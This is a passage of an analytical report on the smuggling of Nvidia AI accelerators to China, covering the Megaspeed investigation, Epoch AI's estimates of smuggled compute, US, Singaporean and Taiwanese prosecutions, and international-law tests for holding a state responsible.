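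Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, gives another account of the 50,000. In this version, the count Nvidia gave US officials of chips sold to Megaspeed through hardware partners was 50,000 too low. The two accounts may describe the same mistake. If Nvidia's inspectors worked from a list that was 50,000 chips short, they could have found everything on it and concluded that nothing was missing. Nvidia told Bloomberg in mid-November 2025 that everything was where it should be. A month later it said it had checked more warehouses and found the missing hardware there, but it didn't say how many chips it had found. Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia told Washington it had visited said they had no Megaspeed hardware, which casts some doubt on the 86,000 as well.

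In November 2026 Megaspeed announced that it had hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections*. The census could settle most of these questions if the firm gets the serial numbers from Nvidia and the server makers, but it may repeat the same mistake if the firm uses Megaspeed's own list.

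### The case against Megaspeed so far

The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, after its monitoring picked up signs of possible diversion. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to the company, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. Also in June, BIS agents and Singapore officers carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. This chronology comes from the two departments' joint statement of November 2026. Business Today notes that the statement did not announce any charges.

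Deliveries seem to have continued after the "no sell" listing. Megaspeed imported about $787 million worth of GB300s in November 2025. Nvidia says it has banned all sales and shipments to Megaspeed since June 2025, except for parts and replacements that the Commerce Department allowed. But the 17,544 GPUs in that import equal about a fifth of the stock Nvidia had catalogued, far too many for ordinary spares. Hardware partners may have supplied them, which would fit the gap in Nvidia's count of partner sales. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* cites a New York Times report that large shipments to Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, continued for eight months after the listing.

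Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Its December 2025 statement, which it reposted in November 2026, said inspections by BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had found "no evidence of any violations", according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). Nvidia has called the diversion claims "thoroughly investigated and debunked". The Malaysian ministry replied that it "has never cleared" Megaspeed or Speedmatrix and that its visits were routine, CNA's *Malaysia says probing Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion* reports. The ministry is now checking with customs whether Speedmatrix re-exported any chips. Singapore's police are examining whether servers declared for Malaysia were sent on elsewhere. Their investigation covers Megaspeed and six individuals, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed,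 checks for illegal chip re-exports*.

The case became a scandal in the autumn of 2026, but the revelations don't show where the chips are.

On 23 November 2026 BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List, citing a "significant risk" that they would divert advanced computing products, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. The listing requires a licence for everything subject to US export rules, and officials will normally refuse applications. The Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞's *米商務省、Megaspeedなど7社をエンティティリストに 東南アジア経由の先端半導体の転用を警戒* (2026) notes that the rule doesn't describe any actual diversion. So the listing is a judgement about risk and doesn't explain the missing 50,000.

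The rule gives researchers names and addresses to look for in shipment records. Speedmatrix shares three addresses with another listed company, PT Megaspeed International, and a third listed company, MSFusion, gives the unit next door to one of those addresses. A search for only "Megaspeed" would miss Speedmatrix and MSFusion.

Four days later, Bloomberg reported that restricted Blackwell hardware was in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang. A Chinese company, Shanghai Shuoyao, had offered a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs as collateral for a loan, and the lender's filings included the rack's serial number. The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* says journalists looked up the number in a public warranty database and found that Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, had built the rack. Gigabyte wouldn't say who had bought it. Shanghai Shuoyao says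 it is one of Megaspeed's service providers, but Engadget's *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center* notes that Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed diverted chips to the site. Gigabyte's sales records should identify the first buyer, so investigators who can get them would learn whether the rack was ever Megaspeed's.

Internal records that Reuters obtained offer some support for an innocent explanation. They list $13.3 billion in chip deals, including a $1.52 billion order from Apex, Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, for 440 Blackwell systems, according to Business Today's *Megaspeed recorded $13.3 billion in Nvidia chip deals with Alibaba unit, others*. That is $3.45 million per system. At the average price of the November 2025 imports, 72 GB300s would cost $3.2 million, so the systems are probably 72-GPU racks, which would make the order about 32,000 GPUs. The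 order was part of an agreement to supply computing power from data centres outside China, which US rules still broadly allowed in 2025. A Chinese customer that could legally rent this many chips had less reason to smuggle them. However, the records don't identify who used the computing power or show that any hardware went to China. Apex is also on the Entity List, and Alibaba says it has never diverted chips.

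### Epoch AI's estimate of the total

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, estimates that smugglers had taken 660,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, so a newer B200 counts as about two and a half. The total excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

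Epoch made two estimates, one from reports of the resale market in China and one from alleged diversions outside it. For each, Epoch repeatedly drew random values for the uncertain inputs and recorded the range of results.

The resale estimate multiplies the number of vendors by the number of chips each sells. The middle of Epoch's ranges for 2024 is about 75 vendors each selling 1,600 chips a year, or 120,000 in total. Epoch assumes that vendors handle about 82 per cent of smuggled chips, which raises the total to nearly 150,000. The number of chips per vendor is very uncertain, with a range from 204 to 12,000.

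The diversion estimate starts from a list of allegations totalling 282,000 H100-equivalents. Megaspeed accounts for 111,000 of these and the Super Micro case for 141,000, so two unproven cases make up almost 90 per cent of the total. In Epoch's model, anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing GPUs may have reached China, along with between half and all of the Super Micro servers. The model also assumes that reports are about 80 per cent accurate, then scales the result up to account for undetected smuggling.

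A simplified version of the calculation shows how much the last step matters. Using the midpoints for the two large cases, the counts are 106,000 for Super Micro, 56,000 for Megaspeed and 30,000 for everything else, which add up to about 191,000 before rounding. Multiplying by 0.8 to adjust for accuracy leaves 153,000. If investigators and journalists have detected a quarter of all smuggling, the total is 153,000 ÷ 0.25, or about 610,000. The table repeats the calculation for other assumptions.

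| Share of smuggling detected | None of Megaspeed's missing GPUs reached China | Half did | All did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 million | 1.5 million | 2.0 million |
| 25% | 430,000 | 610,000 | 790,000 |
| 80% | 140,000 | 190,000 | 250,000 |

Epoch's own diversion estimate is 530,000, with an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Changing only the detection rate produces nearly the same range in the middle column, so most of the uncertainty comes from that rate. Epoch's text gives a range of 10 to 80 per cent for the detection rate, while a note gives 10 to 60, both with a median of about 25 per cent.

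That median rests partly on comparisons with tax evasion, where about 25 per cent comes to light, and corporate fraud, where about 33 per cent does, but chip smuggling may be quite different. Epoch argues that detection should be easier than for some other illicit trades, because catching a repeat offender also reveals earlier shipments. The rate probably also depends on the size of the scheme. Dividing the Megaspeed case by 0.25 assumes that for every GPU it diverted, another three went through undetected schemes. But Megaspeed was Nvidia's largest buyer in Southeast Asia, and there can't be many other companies of that size. With invented detection rates of 60 per cent for smuggling in very large schemes and 10 per cent for the rest, the total would be about 455,000 instead of 610,000.

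Epoch combines its resale estimate of 700,000 with its diversion estimate by averaging random draws from each, giving more weight to diversion. This narrows the interval because high draws from one estimate are often averaged with low draws from the other. The narrowing is fair if the errors are independent, but both estimates rely heavily on the same newspapers' reporting, so the true uncertainty is probably wider. Epoch also calls it "almost certain" that the total exceeds 300,000, which is a little too confident given that its own model gives a 5 per cent chance that the total is below 290,000.

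Two earlier estimates are lower. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated smuggling in 2024. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, used their figure as a starting point for an estimate for 2025.

| Median estimate | CNAS and ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 | 169,000 |
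| Chips, 2025 | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| Chips, both years | 378,000 | 466,000 |
| H100-equivalents, both years | 452,000 | 663,000 |

(The medians for single years don't add up to the median for both years together.) Epoch's estimate is 23 per cent higher in chips but 47 per cent higher in computing power, because it assumes that more of the chips were recent models. The agreement between the estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure and Epoch based much of its resale model on CNAS's method. A mistake about the number of vendors would therefore affect all three.

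Nvidia disputes that smuggling matters much. Jensen Huang had repeatedly said that he had seen no evidence of diversion to China, according to Savov, in *US detains two for allegedly smuggling $160 mn Nvidia AI chips*. In October 2026 the company called the known diversion insignificant. Whether it was right depends on whether "known" includes allegations. Epoch's comparison implies that China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own production by the end of 2025. The 1,776 H100s in the Houston company's plea deal are about 0.15 per cent of that total, which is insignificant, but the full list of allegations comes to about a quarter of it.

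## Criminal cases against AI chip smuggling networks

Since 2025, prosecutors in the United States, Singapore and Taiwan have charged more than two dozen people over diverted AI servers. Customs figures can suggest that chips are missing, but prosecutors have to show who moved them and what that person knew. Their court papers are the most detailed public accounts of how the smuggling works, although nearly all give only the prosecution's side.

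### The cases since 2023

A US criminal case may start with a complaint, an investigator's sworn accusation, or with an indictment, which a grand jury has approved. Neither proves guilt, but a guilty plea is an admission in court and counts as a conviction. The charges in the table begin in 2025, though the alleged smuggling goes back to 2023 or earlier.

| Where and when charged | Defendants | Hardware and value | Alleged route | Main charges | Last reported status |
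|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, February 2025 | Aaron Woon, Alan Wei, Li Ming | Dell and Supermicro servers, about $390 million | Singapore to Malaysia; final destination unconfirmed | Fraud against the suppliers | Charged |
| California, August 2025 | Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang of ALX Solutions | Nvidia accelerators, tens of millions of dollars | Singapore and Malaysia to China | Export-control violation | Charged by complaint |
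| Florida, November 2025 | Hon Ning Ho, Brian Raymond, Cham Li, Jing Chen | About 400 A100s exported; 50 H200s and 10 computers with H100s stopped | Malaysia and Thailand to China | Conspiracy, smuggling, money laundering | Indicted |
| Texas, unsealed December 2025 | Alan Hsu and his company, Hao Global | H100s and H200s, at least $160 million including attempts | Singapore and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China | Smuggling, unlawful export | Both pleaded guilty in October 2025 |
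| Texas investigation, December 2025 | Fanyue Gong, Benlin Yuan | Over $30 million seized | US warehouses to Hong Kong and China | Conspiracy | Charged by complaint |
| New York, March 2026 | Yih-Shyan Liaw, Ruei-Tsang Chang, Ting-Wei Sun | Supermicro servers; $2.5 billion sold, at least $510 million allegedly diverted | Taiwan and Southeast Asia to China | Conspiracy | Sun pleaded guilty; Liaw pleaded not guilty; Chang at large |
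| Georgia, March 2026 | Stanley Zheng, Matthew Kelly, Tommy English | Orders for 750 and 500 servers, the first worth about $170 million; none delivered | Thailand to China | Conspiracy | Charged by complaint |
| Taiwan, August 2026 | Nine people | 130 B300 servers, of which 74 allegedly reached China | Direct, or through Indonesia or Japan | Illegal export | Indicted |
| California, September 2026 | Greg Lui of Earthmade Computer | Servers with A100s and H100s, over $300 million | Malaysia and Singapore to China | Conspiracy, smuggling, money-laundering conspiracy | Arrested 1 October 2026 |

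Courts may already have decided some of the cases listed as charged. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* reports that the records of five American cases include guilty pleas, judgments and a decision to exclude key evidence, but it doesn't match most of these to a defendant. Sources also differ slightly on the number of people charged in Taiwan. EconoTimes gives nine, while the title of Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) gives eight.

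The US Commerce and Justice Departments said in a joint statement on 16 November 2026 that 17 defendants in six investigations faced charges over smuggled semiconductors, according to The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026). Business Today says the count covers only the Trump administration. The table's American rows give the same totals if Hao Global counts as a defendant and the two Texas rows count as one investigation (2 + 4 + 4 + 3 + 3 + 1 = 17). EconoTimes counts 14 defendants in five cases, which matches the table if it left out the ALX Solutions case and counted only people.

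The statement also refers to "billions of dollars' worth" of semiconductors. The Supermicro-related case accounts for $2.5 billion, about 80 per cent of the value in the American cases. Another $170 million comes from a Thai order that the seller never shipped. The Texas figure also includes attempted exports. Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips* reports that prosecutors estimate about $50 million of Hsu's chips reached China. In KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025), the US attorney says agents kept roughly another $100 million from leaving.

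### Supermicro's servers and the friendly auditor

Liaw was a co-founder, director and senior vice president of Supermicro, Chang managed its Taiwan office, and Sun was an outside broker. Supermicro is not a defendant. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang told executives of a Southeast Asian company which servers to order. Supermicro assembled many of the machines in the United States and sent them through its Taiwanese facilities to the Southeast Asian company. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes for China. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that the Southeast Asian company was Thai and that the servers went to Alibaba, which denies receiving them.

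The $2.5 billion that news stories often cite for this case is the value of the Southeast Asian company's purchases in 2024 and 2025, not of the servers allegedly diverted to China. The US Department of Justice gives a value for the diverted servers only for about three weeks, from late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million worth, a fifth of the two-year purchases, allegedly went to China. The buyers may have been hurrying to get ahead of the AI Diffusion Rule.

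Supermicro's compliance staff noticed the growing orders, put shipments on hold and began audits, according to the indictment summarised in *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang is also accused of managing the auditors' access, arranging for a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases to make the buyer appear to have enough data-centre space for its servers.

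EconoTimes reports that in August 2025 the compliance team recorded 2,107 servers at the buyer's premises. Prosecutors say the buyer showed inspectors dummy servers. If so, the audit was worse than useless, because it gave Supermicro a document that seemed to prove the servers were still there.

During the Commerce Department's own inspection in December 2025, Sun allegedly answered questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that he has since pleaded guilty to four conspiracies: to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. The March charges did not include obstruction. Tom's Hardware reported the plea before 2 November, although EconoTimes dates the plea agreement to 12 November.

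Sun admitted some of the allegations in his plea, but it doesn't bind Liaw, who can still argue that he didn't know where the servers were going. The plea agreement requires Sun to give information and testimony if prosecutors ask. Liaw is free on a $5 million bond and due in court on 3 May 2027. The judge is to sentence Sun that September, by which time the court should know how useful Sun's help has been.

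Supermicro's chief executive, Charles Liang, says the three men deceived the company too, and its independent directors have opened an investigation. Prosecutors haven't said what first alerted them. The compliance team's holds may have done so, but no published evidence shows that anyone at Supermicro reported the team's doubts to the government.

### The Thai orders that the seller refused

Similar checks by a seller worked in the Georgia case. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese national and two U.S. citizens charged with conspiring*, Zheng, Kelly and English began looking for restricted servers in May 2023. Zheng ran a company in Hong Kong, and the other two had technology businesses in New York and Georgia. That October, English ordered 750 servers from a Californian company, supposedly for a buyer in Thailand, and 600 of them contained restricted chips. He signed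 a certificate that the servers were not destined for China, and in January 2024 he paid more than $20 million towards the price.

CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* identifies the seller as probably Supermicro, because a redacted purchase order still showed a Supermicro model number. That order, dated 29 December 2023, is for only 232 servers, at $61.8 million. It may have been a revision of the October order or a first instalment of it.

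English seems to have exposed the scheme himself when he asked the seller, which was preparing a compliance review, to add Zheng and Kelly to the email thread. The seller replied that it was "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was on the list, and pointed out that Zheng's company was based in China. In early February the chip maker, presumably Nvidia, tried and failed to verify the Thai end user. CRN reports that the chip maker's employees expressed suspicions, after which the seller put the order on hold and refunded the money.

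English tried again in April 2024 with a second Thai company and a new end-user certificate, this time for 500 servers, but that order failed too. (CRN reports 500 accelerators, which would be far fewer servers.) Nvidia told CRN that the case proves Nvidia's checks work, which is fair for these two orders.

The government learned of the scheme separately in early 2024, when BIS received an anonymous email accusing English's company of transshipment. It included screenshots of English's emails with Zheng. The sender's identity isn't publicly known.

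The complaint's main evidence came two years later. On 13 February 2026, border officers took Kelly's laptop and phone when he landed at Newark on a flight from Rome. The phone contained a WhatsApp group called "GPU Partnership", in which the three had allegedly discussed the price of the chips in China and how to satisfy the seller's compliance team. When Kelly drafted a message inviting others to act as a "pass through partner" for Chinese customers, Zheng told him to remove every mention of China and added that nobody could use their conversation as evidence against them. Agents filed the complaint five weeks after officers took the phone.

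Some of the messages may help the defence. English wrote that he wanted it in writing that nothing illegal was going on, because he could not risk his relationship with the seller. His lawyers could argue that this shows he believed the deal was lawful. Prosecutors will presumably point to another message in which he said he had faked the details about the customer weeks earlier. Gerut (2026), in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*, reported that the government had until June 2026 to decide on formal charges.

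### An inspection in Taiwan

The Taiwanese indictment describes insiders defeating a seller's checks, as in the New York case. *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs*, from Tom's Hardware, relays an account of the indictment from Digitimes, a Taiwanese trade newspaper. Supermicro's Taiwanese subsidiary sells B300 servers only to approved buyers, who must promise not to re-export them to sanctioned parties. An order for eight or more triggers a joint site visit. A trading firm called Flying Tiger Tech gained approval and ordered 130 servers through a listed distributor, so Supermicro never examined where the firm's money came from.

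Flying Tiger said it would install the servers in rented data-centre space in Taiwan, but it showed a price quotation instead of a lease. In September 2025 inspectors found a working site without the racks, power or bandwidth for 130 servers, and nobody objected. The servers would have needed 1.6 to 2.1 megawatts if each held eight accelerators and each accelerator needed 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including cooling. An inspector could have rejected the site for lack of power without checking any serial numbers.

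A sales manager at Nvidia's Taiwan office allegedly told headquarters that the inspection was complete. One Supermicro manager is accused of coaching the buyer, and another of taking a share of the commissions after learning where the servers were going. Of the first 74 servers, 16 went directly to China, 50 went through Indonesia and eight went through Japan. The reported profit of $21.2 million comes to about $287,000 a server, which helps explain why a salesman might ignore a missing lease.

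### How each case began and what carried the proof

None of the AI chip cases is known to have started, as a weapons trace does, with an object found at its destination.

| Case | First known warning | Main published evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Anonymous tip | Statements to suppliers about the end user |
| ALX Solutions | Not disclosed | Export records, payments from China and Hong Kong, phone messages |
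| Florida | Not disclosed | False contracts and paperwork, wire transfers |
| Texas: Hsu | Not disclosed | Wire transfers, shipping documents, his guilty plea |
| Texas: Gong and Yuan | Apparently the logistics company's staff | Undercover visit, group chats, seized boards |
| Supermicro-related | Not disclosed; the company had held shipments | Messages, camera footage, Sun's guilty plea |
| Thailand | Anonymous tip; the seller also had doubts | Emails and phone messages |
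| Taiwan | Apparently a customs query | Inspection records, forged documents |
| Lui | Not disclosed | Bank records, emails, a packing list |

Five of the nine rows have no disclosed starting point. Prosecutors don't have to explain how they first heard of a crime, and they may be protecting an informant or an intelligence source. Somebody may have reported a serial number seen in a Chinese data centre, but no published charge mentions such a report.

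The hardware that investigators are known to have handled was still being exported. In February 2025 Commerce agents stopped 32 of Hsu's chips in Atlanta, and that May others seized the relabelled boards in New Jersey. Taiwanese customs apparently held up the last 56 of Flying Tiger's servers, declared for Japan, by asking for an export permit. The defendants applied for one with faked images of Supermicro's website. The dummy servers are a special case, useful as evidence because they were fake.

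Prosecutors rely on what people wrote down to show where goods went after export. The Lui indictment has the best example. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026), Lui ordered 27 servers with H100s for about $7.6 million, and a packing list shows them going to Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterwards, an alleged co-conspirator emailed a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone to China. A component trace would have found the sale and the delivery to Malaysia, but probably nothing beyond the recipient. The email, if truthful, shows that the servers went on to China.

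Payments can similarly expose a false customer. When it announced the ALX charges, the Justice Department said that the goods were paid for by companies in Hong Kong and China, not by the freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia that received them. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) reports that Lui's company received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies between January and October 2024. Exporters normally pay shipping companies, so payments in the other direction suggest that somebody else was buying.

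The Florida defendants allegedly bought accelerators through a company called Janford Realtor, which had no real-estate business. Fox Business' *2 Americans, 2 Chinese nationals accused of illegally exporting Nvidia GPUs* reports that they received more than $3.8 million in transfers from China. Hao Global, which had almost no assets of its own, received over $50 million that originated in China.

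### Warrants, subpoenas and letters

When a UN panel traces goods to a broker, it can only write a letter. If a panel had traced goods to ALX Solutions, it could have asked who was paying for them but could not have examined the company's bank account. American prosecutors can subpoena a bank's records, and a judge can authorise a search of an office or phone. Border officers have wider powers over travellers' devices, as in Kelly's case at Newark.

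Criminal cases can also give defendants a reason to talk, because those who cooperate may get a shorter sentence. Sun dealt with both the Southeast Asian buyer and the people who hid the servers, so he may know things that no sales record contains.

Even before a criminal case begins, American officials can make something close to a trace request, and exporters are legally required to answer. Exporters must keep records of controlled sales and produce them when BIS asks, as it asked Nvidia about Megaspeed. The Legal 500 warns companies that the government may examine a supplier's records of their purchases before contacting them.

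These powers mostly end at the US border. An American judge can't send agents into a data centre in Shenzhen, and prosecutors need the Malaysian authorities' help to get documents from Malaysia. A UN panel has much weaker powers, but they come from the Security Council, and in principle every UN member should cooperate with the panel. That backing helped the Yemen panel to question Iran about the weapon sights.

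A panel also publishes more of what it finds, including packing lists and serial numbers that other investigators can use later. Most of the evidence in a criminal case may never become public if the defendant pleads guilty. Many records in Hsu's case were still unavailable when prosecutors announced his plea, and the details of any cooperation by Sun are secret. A panel or private tracer trying to match serial numbers from these cases with its own would have very little information to use.

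### Who and what the cases leave out

**Defendants abroad.** Prosecutors say Chang lives in Taiwan. Neither Taiwan nor mainland China has an extradition treaty with the United States. American authorities could arrest Zheng, who is from Hong Kong, because he was in California, and they got Kelly's phone because Kelly flew home. No American case in the table includes charges against the company or institution that ended up with the chips. Other governments can prosecute people the Americans can't reach, as Taiwan has done, but only under their own laws. Singapore, for example, charged its three defendants with lying to the suppliers about who would use the servers.

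Investigators are more likely to detect some smuggling networks than others. All six American investigations involve people living in the United States or hardware from American companies. A network that bought Taiwanese-built servers through a Malaysian reseller and paid from Hong Kong would leave much less evidence for American investigators to find. Smugglers who put their plans in writing are also easier to convict. If others learn from Zheng's messages to avoid doing so, later cases will have less of the written evidence that the current ones have relied on.

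Prosecutors have brought charges over only a small part of the estimated trade. The hardware that allegedly or admittedly reached China totals $860 million, with $50 million in Hsu's case, $300 million in Lui's and $510 million in the Supermicro-related case. Lui's 27 servers cost about $35,000 per accelerator, assuming eight in each. At that price, $860 million would buy about 25,000 chips, or 5 per cent of Epoch AI's median estimate for 2024 and 2025. Counting all $2.5 billion of the Supermicro sales raises the share to about 17 per cent. Both percentages are rough, since newer servers cost more, some of Lui's sales date from 2023, and Epoch's estimate relies partly on the Supermicro allegations.

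Criminal cases against smugglers are slow. BIS received the tip about English in early 2024, and agents filed charges in March 2026. Lui's alleged exports ended in 2024, almost two years before his indictment. David Rybicki, a defence lawyer at K&L Gates, told Gerut that most such investigations take years. By then the buyer has had the chips for much of their useful life. Prosecutions may still deter other smugglers, but with a profit of $287,000 per server, the deterrent has to be strong.

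The government's claim that its penalties have risen eighteen-fold is not good evidence of such deterrence, because the figure covers all export-control cases. Gerut reports nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over semiconductor technology for China in the year to May 2026. Of that, $347 million came from two cases that were not about smuggled accelerators, against Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, and Cadence, which makes chip-design software.

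American prosecutors have to prove every element of an offence beyond reasonable doubt, and for export violations this includes showing that the defendant acted willfully. Hsu had acknowledged in writing that the chips couldn't leave the country without a licence, which helped the prosecutors. Without such a document, a jury may acquit a broker even though the chips plainly went to China, so an acquittal would be weak evidence that no diversion took place. Judges can also exclude evidence because of how agents obtained it, but a panel could still consider that evidence.

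Criminal courts try people and companies, and the charges seldom depend on what a government did. In the Texas case, prosecutors did not speculate on whether a foreign government was involved. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), an FBI official alleges that Lui sold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of technology to the Chinese government. But a jury could convict Lui without deciding whether that claim is true, because the offence is exporting the servers to China without a licence, whoever received them.

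## From a traced chip to the responsibility of a state

A component trace links a recovered part to a list of buyers, and a criminal conviction establishes what one of those buyers did. Neither normally shows that a government is responsible. To show that, investigators have to attribute someone's conduct to the state and identify an international obligation that the conduct broke.

### Whose conduct counts as the state's

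The usual starting point is the *Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), written by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. The articles aren't a treaty, although the UN General Assembly attached them to a resolution. In *Bosnia and Herzegovina v. Serbia and Montenegro* (2007), the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, treated Articles 4 and 8 as customary law, which binds states even without a treaty. The court did not decide whether the other articles on attribution are also customary law.

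Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act if an action or a failure to act is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. If a ministry imports smuggled accelerators, the import is attributable to the state, but the state has wronged another country only if a treaty or another international rule forbade the import.

The other articles determine whose conduct is attributable.

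| Article | Whose conduct counts | Example that would qualify | Example that probably wouldn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | State organs, such as a ministry, an army or a regional government | An army laboratory buys smuggled accelerators | An army engineer buys one for a private business |
| 5 | A body that the law empowers to exercise government authority, while it is doing so | A private firm with legal power to approve chip transfers approves a false one | The same firm buys smuggled chips for its own office |
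| 8 | People acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control | A ministry gives a broker a list of accelerators to smuggle | A broker smuggles chips in the hope that a ministry will buy them |
| 11 | Anyone, if the state acknowledges and adopts the conduct as its own | A government takes over a smuggled cluster and declares the smuggling a national operation | A government praises a company that owns such a cluster |

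State-owned companies are the hardest to classify, and there are a lot of them. China's central government alone owns more than 51,000 enterprises, according to Baetens (2021). Berne Union's *State responsibility for acts of SOEs* explains that a company that is legally separate from the state is strongly presumed not to be a state organ. State ownership isn't enough to overturn this presumption. One would have to show that the company is highly integrated into the state's structure.

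Article 5 doesn't cover most of these companies either. The commission's commentary, which IHRDA reproduces, gives the example of a private security firm whose guards have legal powers over prisoners. The firm's conduct counts as the state's only when it relates to those powers. A state-owned telephone company that buys smuggled servers for its own data centre is doing what any private company might do.

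### Corfu Channel and what a state must have known

A state can also be responsible for failing to stop somebody else. On 22 October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, in a channel that the British navy had swept in 1944 and checked again in early 1945. Three weeks after the explosions, minesweepers found 22 mines there. The International Court of Justice (1949) held Albania responsible, although nobody had proved who laid them.

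Britain suggested that Albania had laid the mines itself but offered almost no evidence, and Albania had no navy. Britain's main argument was that two Yugoslav warships had laid them with Albania's connivance. A witness said he had seen mines being loaded onto two Yugoslav minesweepers, which left port about four days before the explosions and returned a few days after them. The court found that this didn't prove the ships had laid these mines, and that a treaty of friendship between Albania and Yugoslavia didn't show that the two had committed a crime together. A chip investigation that had found a purchase, a plausible route and two friendly governments would have a similar gap in its evidence.

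Britain won on the more modest claim that Albania must have known about the mines, whoever had laid them. The court held that control over territory alone neither proves knowledge nor shifts the burden of proof. However, a state can't answer a request for an explanation just by saying that it knows nothing. Since outsiders can't investigate inside its borders, the court allowed them "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence", provided the inferences left no room for reasonable doubt.

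Two sets of facts met that standard. The first was Albania's behaviour. It had watched the channel closely since at least May 1946, when it fired at two British cruisers, and its lookouts had orders to report every movement. After the minesweepers found the mines, Albania protested against the British ships but not against whoever had mined its waters. It opened no inquiry, whereas Greece immediately appointed a commission.

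The other was that the lookouts could hardly have missed the operation. The nearest mine was 500 metres from the shore, and the court's experts estimated that the minelayers had spent at least two hours in the area. The experts ran a test with a blacked-out, 27-metre motor vessel on a moonless night. From one lookout post, they heard it at 1,800 metres and saw it at 570 metres.

Albania sighted the warships almost two hours before the first explosion and did nothing to warn them. The court based its decision partly on every state's obligation not to knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate other states' rights.

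### Bosnia v. Serbia on control and prevention

The 2007 case concerned the genocide at Srebrenica in July 1995. The court found that members of the Bosnian Serb army's main staff had decided on the killings. The Federal Republic of Yugoslavia, whose legal responsibilities Serbia later inherited, had close political, military and financial links with that army. The court considered several ways Yugoslavia might have been responsible.

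| Question | Important evidence | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Was the Bosnian Serb army a Yugoslav organ, or completely dependent on Yugoslavia? | Yugoslavia paid some of its officers, but it had real autonomy | No |
| Did Yugoslavia order or control the massacres? | Dutch and American studies found no evidence that it had taken part in them | No |
| Was Yugoslavia an accomplice? | It had given aid, but nobody conclusively showed that it knew of the decision to kill | No |
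| Did it fail to prevent the genocide? | It had unusual influence and clear warnings, and showed no attempt to stop the killings | Yes |

Bosnia had relied on a test from the UN's criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia that required only overall control of an armed group. The International Court of Justice rejected this test for state responsibility. It required the state to have had "effective control" of, or given instructions for, each operation in which the violations occurred. Under this standard, funding and general influence would be poor evidence that a state was responsible for chip smuggling. A ministry may subsidise an AI company, appoint its managers and know that it needs accelerators without having directed it to smuggle any.

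A breach of the duty to prevent genocide is much easier to prove. The duty applies once a state knows, or should know, that there is a serious risk of genocide, and requires the state to use whatever means it reasonably can. How much it can do depends on its ties with the people concerned, its distance from them and its legal powers. The state doesn't have to succeed, but it can't defend itself by proving that its efforts would have failed anyway. It breaches the duty only if the genocide takes place.

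According to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007), the judges found by thirteen votes to two that Serbia had not committed genocide, but by twelve to three that it had violated its duty to prevent genocide.

Two limits of this ruling matter for chips. The court based the duty on the wording of the Genocide Convention and declined to say whether states have a general duty to prevent violations by others. An agreement on AI chips would therefore need to state its own duty to prevent violations. The court also awarded Bosnia no financial compensation for the failure to prevent, because it couldn't be sufficiently certain that Yugoslavia could have averted the genocide. A chip agreement that relied on compensation might face the same problem, so it should specify a more practical remedy, such as returning the chips or stopping further deliveries.

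### Why today's cases don't show a breach by China

The Chinese state institute that awarded a contract for four A100s might well count as an organ of the state. If it did, and the chips arrived, attributing the purchase to China would be fairly easy. But China would still not be in breach, because it has never agreed to be bound by American export rules, and no treaty in force limits who may own AI chips.

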